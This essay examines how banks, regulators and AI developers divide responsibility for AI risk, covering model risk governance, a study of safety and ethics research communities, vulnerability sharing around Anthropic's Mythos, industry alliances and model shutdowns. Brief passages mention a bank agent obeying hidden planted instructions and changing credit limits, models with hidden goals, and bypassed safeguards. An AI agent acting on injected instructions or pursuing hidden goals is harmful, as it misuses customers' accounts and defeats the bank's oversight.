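Banks also disagree internally about who should be in charge of AI risk. *Banks split over AI risk management*, an article on Risk.net, describes one camp that sees AI as a model risk for specialist teams and another that sees it as an enterprise risk for senior leaders. The model teams mostly have control at present. *Model risk in the age of generative AI*, from the same site, describes risk managers struggling with the question "when is a model not a model?"

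Michael Hsu, who ran the OCC from 2021 to February 2025, explained why the question is hard in a 2025 essay for the Systemic Risk Centre. ChatGPT calculates outputs like a model, carries out tasks like software, and comes from an outside supplier like a service. Banks govern models, software and outside services through separate departments with separate rules. A bank that puts AI under model risk management alone may neglect the software and supplier risks. A bank that applies all three sets of rules could still miss what is specific to AI.

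Hsu compares this to the treatment of AAA-rated debt before the 2008 crisis. Markets and regulators put ordinary corporate bonds and complicated bundles of mortgage debt in the same low-risk category because they seemed close enough. Hsu gives three options for handling AI, which are to force it into the existing processes, combine those processes for each use, or build a separate framework.

Model risk teams have a good claim to do the testing because they already have a model inventory, independent reviewers and people who understand statistics. But a validator can't renegotiate the contract with the developer, decide which departments may give an agent access to payments, or accept the loss of a service that thousands of customers use. Those decisions belong to senior leaders. A sensible bank would make an executive accountable for the risk and have the model risk team test the agent,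 though the two sides may still disagree over the budget.

The dispute also affects developers outside the bank. A developer that discovers on a Friday evening that its model obeys a new kind of hidden instruction needs to know whom to call at the bank. If the developer has only the purchasing department's address, the warning could sit unread all weekend while the agent keeps changing limits.

### How separate are safety and ethics researchers?

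The split between frontier safety and responsible AI is the only one here that anyone has measured on a large scale. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. This left 11,831 papers, and they used a language model to discard those mainly about something else. Of the remaining 6,442, 45% matched only safety terms, 46% only ethics terms, and 9.5% both.

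They then built a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written together. Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations were between two safety authors or two ethics authors, well above the share they found when they shuffled the labels at random.

Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics authors' collaborations stay within their own field. These percentages are consistent with the 83.1% figure only if it excludes every collaboration with a mixed author, meaning someone whose papers matched terms from both lists. Mixed authors make up 51% of the network. So the study shows that specialists rarely work with specialists from the other field, but the figure leaves out the people most likely to connect them.

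The abstract also says that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the detailed results are about authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of this concentration therefore comes from a few people writing with many others, which happens in most research networks, and very little comes from the split between the two fields.

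Chains of five or fewer co-authorships also connect only 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled network. But they connect even fewer pairs of ethics researchers, 15.0%, so ethics researchers are slightly further from each other than from safety researchers.

The split seems real but less severe than the headline suggests. Keywords also sort researchers only roughly. The safety list included "validation", so an ethics paper could count as mixed because its abstract mentioned validating a data set. The study covers safety and ethics researchers, not banks, and leaves out preprints and company reports, where frontier developers publish much of their work.

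### Distraction and breadth

Two arguments lie behind much of the hostility. The first, made by critics of frontier safety, is that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harm. They argue that money, talent and attention are limited, so work on speculative disasters takes time away from helping people already harmed by algorithms. In their view, those people, who are disproportionately from marginalised groups, have to wait for justice until researchers have dealt with dangers that may never arrive.

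One reply is that concern about one risk need not reduce concern about another. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in survey experiments with 10,800 people. Reading about existential risk from AI made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about public opinion, but it is little evidence of how foundations divide their grants or legislators divide their time. Safety researchers can also answer that a small chance of an enormous disaster may deserve more attention than a certain but smaller harm.

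The distraction argument is strongest when both kinds of work draw on the same budget. If the hypothetical bank can afford only one more specialist, hiring someone to study hidden goals means not hiring someone to test for discrimination. The argument is weaker when the same work serves both purposes. For example, a tool that shows which inputs drove a model's decision could help to find a hidden goal or a biased decision.

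Safety researchers complain in turn that ethics advice is too broad to act on. An engineer who is told that a system should promote justice may not know what to change in the code. Disputes within the field make this harder. Johnson (2026) argues in *Measuring the Machine* that evaluators should describe the range of values a model expresses rather than reduce it to a single verdict. That may be better research, but a bank still needs a verdict to decide whether to launch a model.

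The complaint that this advice is too vague to implement is fair for some of it, but much of it is specific enough to schedule, such as comparing approval rates, sending the agent the same request in fluent and imperfect English, and giving customers a way to appeal. Some recommendations also sound vague to engineers because they address problems outside the model. If the bank's debt collectors treat customers harshly, retraining the model won't fix that. Advice from frontier safety research can be equally hard to apply, since "make sure the model has no hidden goals" is hardly easier to implement than "make sure the model is fair".

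Roytburg and Miller suggest that the two sides build shared benchmarks, such as one that tests both resistance to attack and fairness between groups. Suppose a new filter cuts the share of attacks that succeed against the agent from 4% to 1%, but also blocks 2% of harmless requests from fluent writers and 9% of those from people still learning English. A reviewer who saw only the attack results would install the filter, while one who saw only the blocked requests would reject it. If both saw all the results, they could at least debate the filter using the same evidence, and perhaps ask for a better one.

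### Sharing software flaws

Banks and developers cooperated most successfully in 2026 on fixing software flaws, a much narrower goal than AI safety. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it to about 50 organisations, including JPMorgan Chase, to find and repair flaws in their own software. By May, the few large banks with access were passing information to smaller banks without it, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Slash Patch Times as Anthropic’s Mythos Exposes Security Gaps*, which relays Reuters. In July Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said that his bank was testing its systems with Mythos and sharing what it learned with its peers, as 鲍 reports in *美银CEO加入担忧行列，警告Mythos正威胁金融系统安全*. Axios' *BNY tests new OpenAI, Anthropic models* (2026) reports that an executive at BNY, another large bank, expected such lessons to reach the developers too.

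None of the four disagreements hinders cooperation much here. A flaw in a widely used program is the same at every bank that runs it, and an attacker could use it to hurt the bank, its customers and other banks. It needs fixing this week, and each bank is responsible for its own repairs. Banks also had a place to send the information, FS-ISAC, the finance industry's group for sharing threat information. Its *Sector Risk Advisory* urges members to develop and test fixes together before anyone discloses a flaw.

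In 1989 the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer described how trappers, amateur collectors and scientists at a Berkeley museum all worked with the same labelled animal specimens, though they wanted them for different reasons. Star and Griesemer called things that make such cooperation possible boundary objects. A report of a software flaw works in the same way, because people can use it without agreeing on what "safe" means. A bank's engineer uses it to write a repair, a supervisor uses it to ask whether the bank has made the repair, and the developer uses it as evidence of what its model can do.

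Cooperation stalled over who could use Anthropic's Mythos model. ChinaTechNews' *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, says that the Federal Reserve had no access for at least three months after warning the banks. Its chairman, Kevin Warsh, was still asking for access in mid-July, and told senators that "we are not the deciders". Anthropic had given access to more than 150 additional organisations in June. Nobody seems to have objected to the Federal Reserve looking for weaknesses in its own systems and those connected to them, but it needed other people's permission to use the model.

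Briefing regulators about a frontier model is easier than giving them access to it. Regulators can learn from a briefing which risks to worry about, but they can't use it to test their own systems. In May Reuters (2026) relayed a report that Anthropic would brief the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules for the G20 economies, at the request of the board's chair, Andrew Bailey. On 31 August Bailey named frontier models among the risks in a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026).

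### Jamie Dimon's group

The industry group that Jamie Dimon promoted has a much wider purpose. It builds on the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, which started in February 2026. According to Utility Dive, some operators of essential services had lost faith in the federal government's willingness and ability to help them. The launch statement on Business Wire lists nine founders, including JPMorgan Chase, AT&T and several energy companies, but no frontier AI developer.

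JPMorgan CEO Jamie Dimon began calling other chief executives in July. *Jamie Dimon leads new industry push to manage AI risks across banking* (Almazora, 2026) describes the aim as a shared understanding of how companies use AI, what risks it brings and which safeguards they need. It says the effort had drawn more than 40 companies, but Webull, relaying the same Reuters story, says only that the organisers had contacted that many and had disclosed no results. *摩根大通CEO戴蒙牵头组建AI风险跨行业联盟* (中财网, 2026) reports that the alliance planned to be fully operational by the end of the year.

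It is too early to say the group has failed, but information about "AI risks" is harder to share than information about a software flaw, because a railway, a water company and a bank use different systems, fear different accidents and protect different customers. Almazora notes that the banks' joint work on testing frontier models for security weaknesses is separate, and it may well produce results sooner. Dimon's group could make a similar start by agreeing on one thing to exchange, such as a short record of each serious agent failure.

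Banks have made some progress on a common language. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, more than 100 financial institutions helped develop the Treasury's AI risk framework, which has 230 control objectives. The historian of science Peter Galison used the term "trading zone" for places where groups with different theories work out a simplified language and exchange what each needs. Physicists and engineers did this when they built radar during the Second World War. The Treasury's AI lexicon could serve as such a language.

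Banks and developers also need commercial terms that both accept, and a shared definition of safety won't provide them. Banks fear that proprietary knowledge they share with developers could help train future competitors, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* (2026). They also resent the cost of protection. PYMNTS's *Banks Grow Weary Over Cost of AI-Powered Threat Protections* (2026) quotes Dimon as comparing it to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists". OpenAI has offered $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support to defenders of essential services, and a related programme gives regional banks access to its models, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). This lowers the price but makes the banks more dependent on a supplier they don't entirely trust.

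### Warnings and sudden shutdowns

On 19 November JPMorgan Chase and six other large companies, including General Motors and Pfizer, launched America's AI Deployer Council to get a bigger say in AI policy. John Bailey, an adviser to the council, told Mills (2026), in *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI*, that developers have to report incidents to regulators but not to the businesses that use their models. Those businesses still have to manage the risk. A bank could therefore keep running an agent for weeks after its regulator learned of a serious flaw in the underlying model.

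Developers have some reason to be careful, because a detailed warning to 1,000 customers would probably also reach attackers and perhaps a plaintiff's lawyer. But software companies have dealt with this for years by telling trusted defenders first and publishing the details once a fix is ready. A developer could send banks a short notice through FS-ISAC that names the affected version, describes what went wrong and gives each bank a way to check its own agent. The developer could send the regulator the same notice.

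John Bailey also worries about a "kill switch", where a safety problem could lead someone to abruptly shut down a model that businesses depend on. Something close to this happened in June 2026, when Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to comply with a federal export control order. *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order* (Crosman, 2026) reports that the government cited a risk that people could bypass the models' safeguards, a risk Anthropic considered minimal. The government later lifted the controls.

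If the hypothetical bank's agent had run on one of those models, it would have stopped working because of a danger unrelated to credit limits. An official worried about national security might readily accept that. The bank would have had customers waiting for decisions and perhaps no staff trained to make them. A few days' notice would have helped, but in a real emergency there may be none. The bank therefore needs a tested way to run without the agent, and the officials and developers who can switch a model off need to know which essential services would stop with it.
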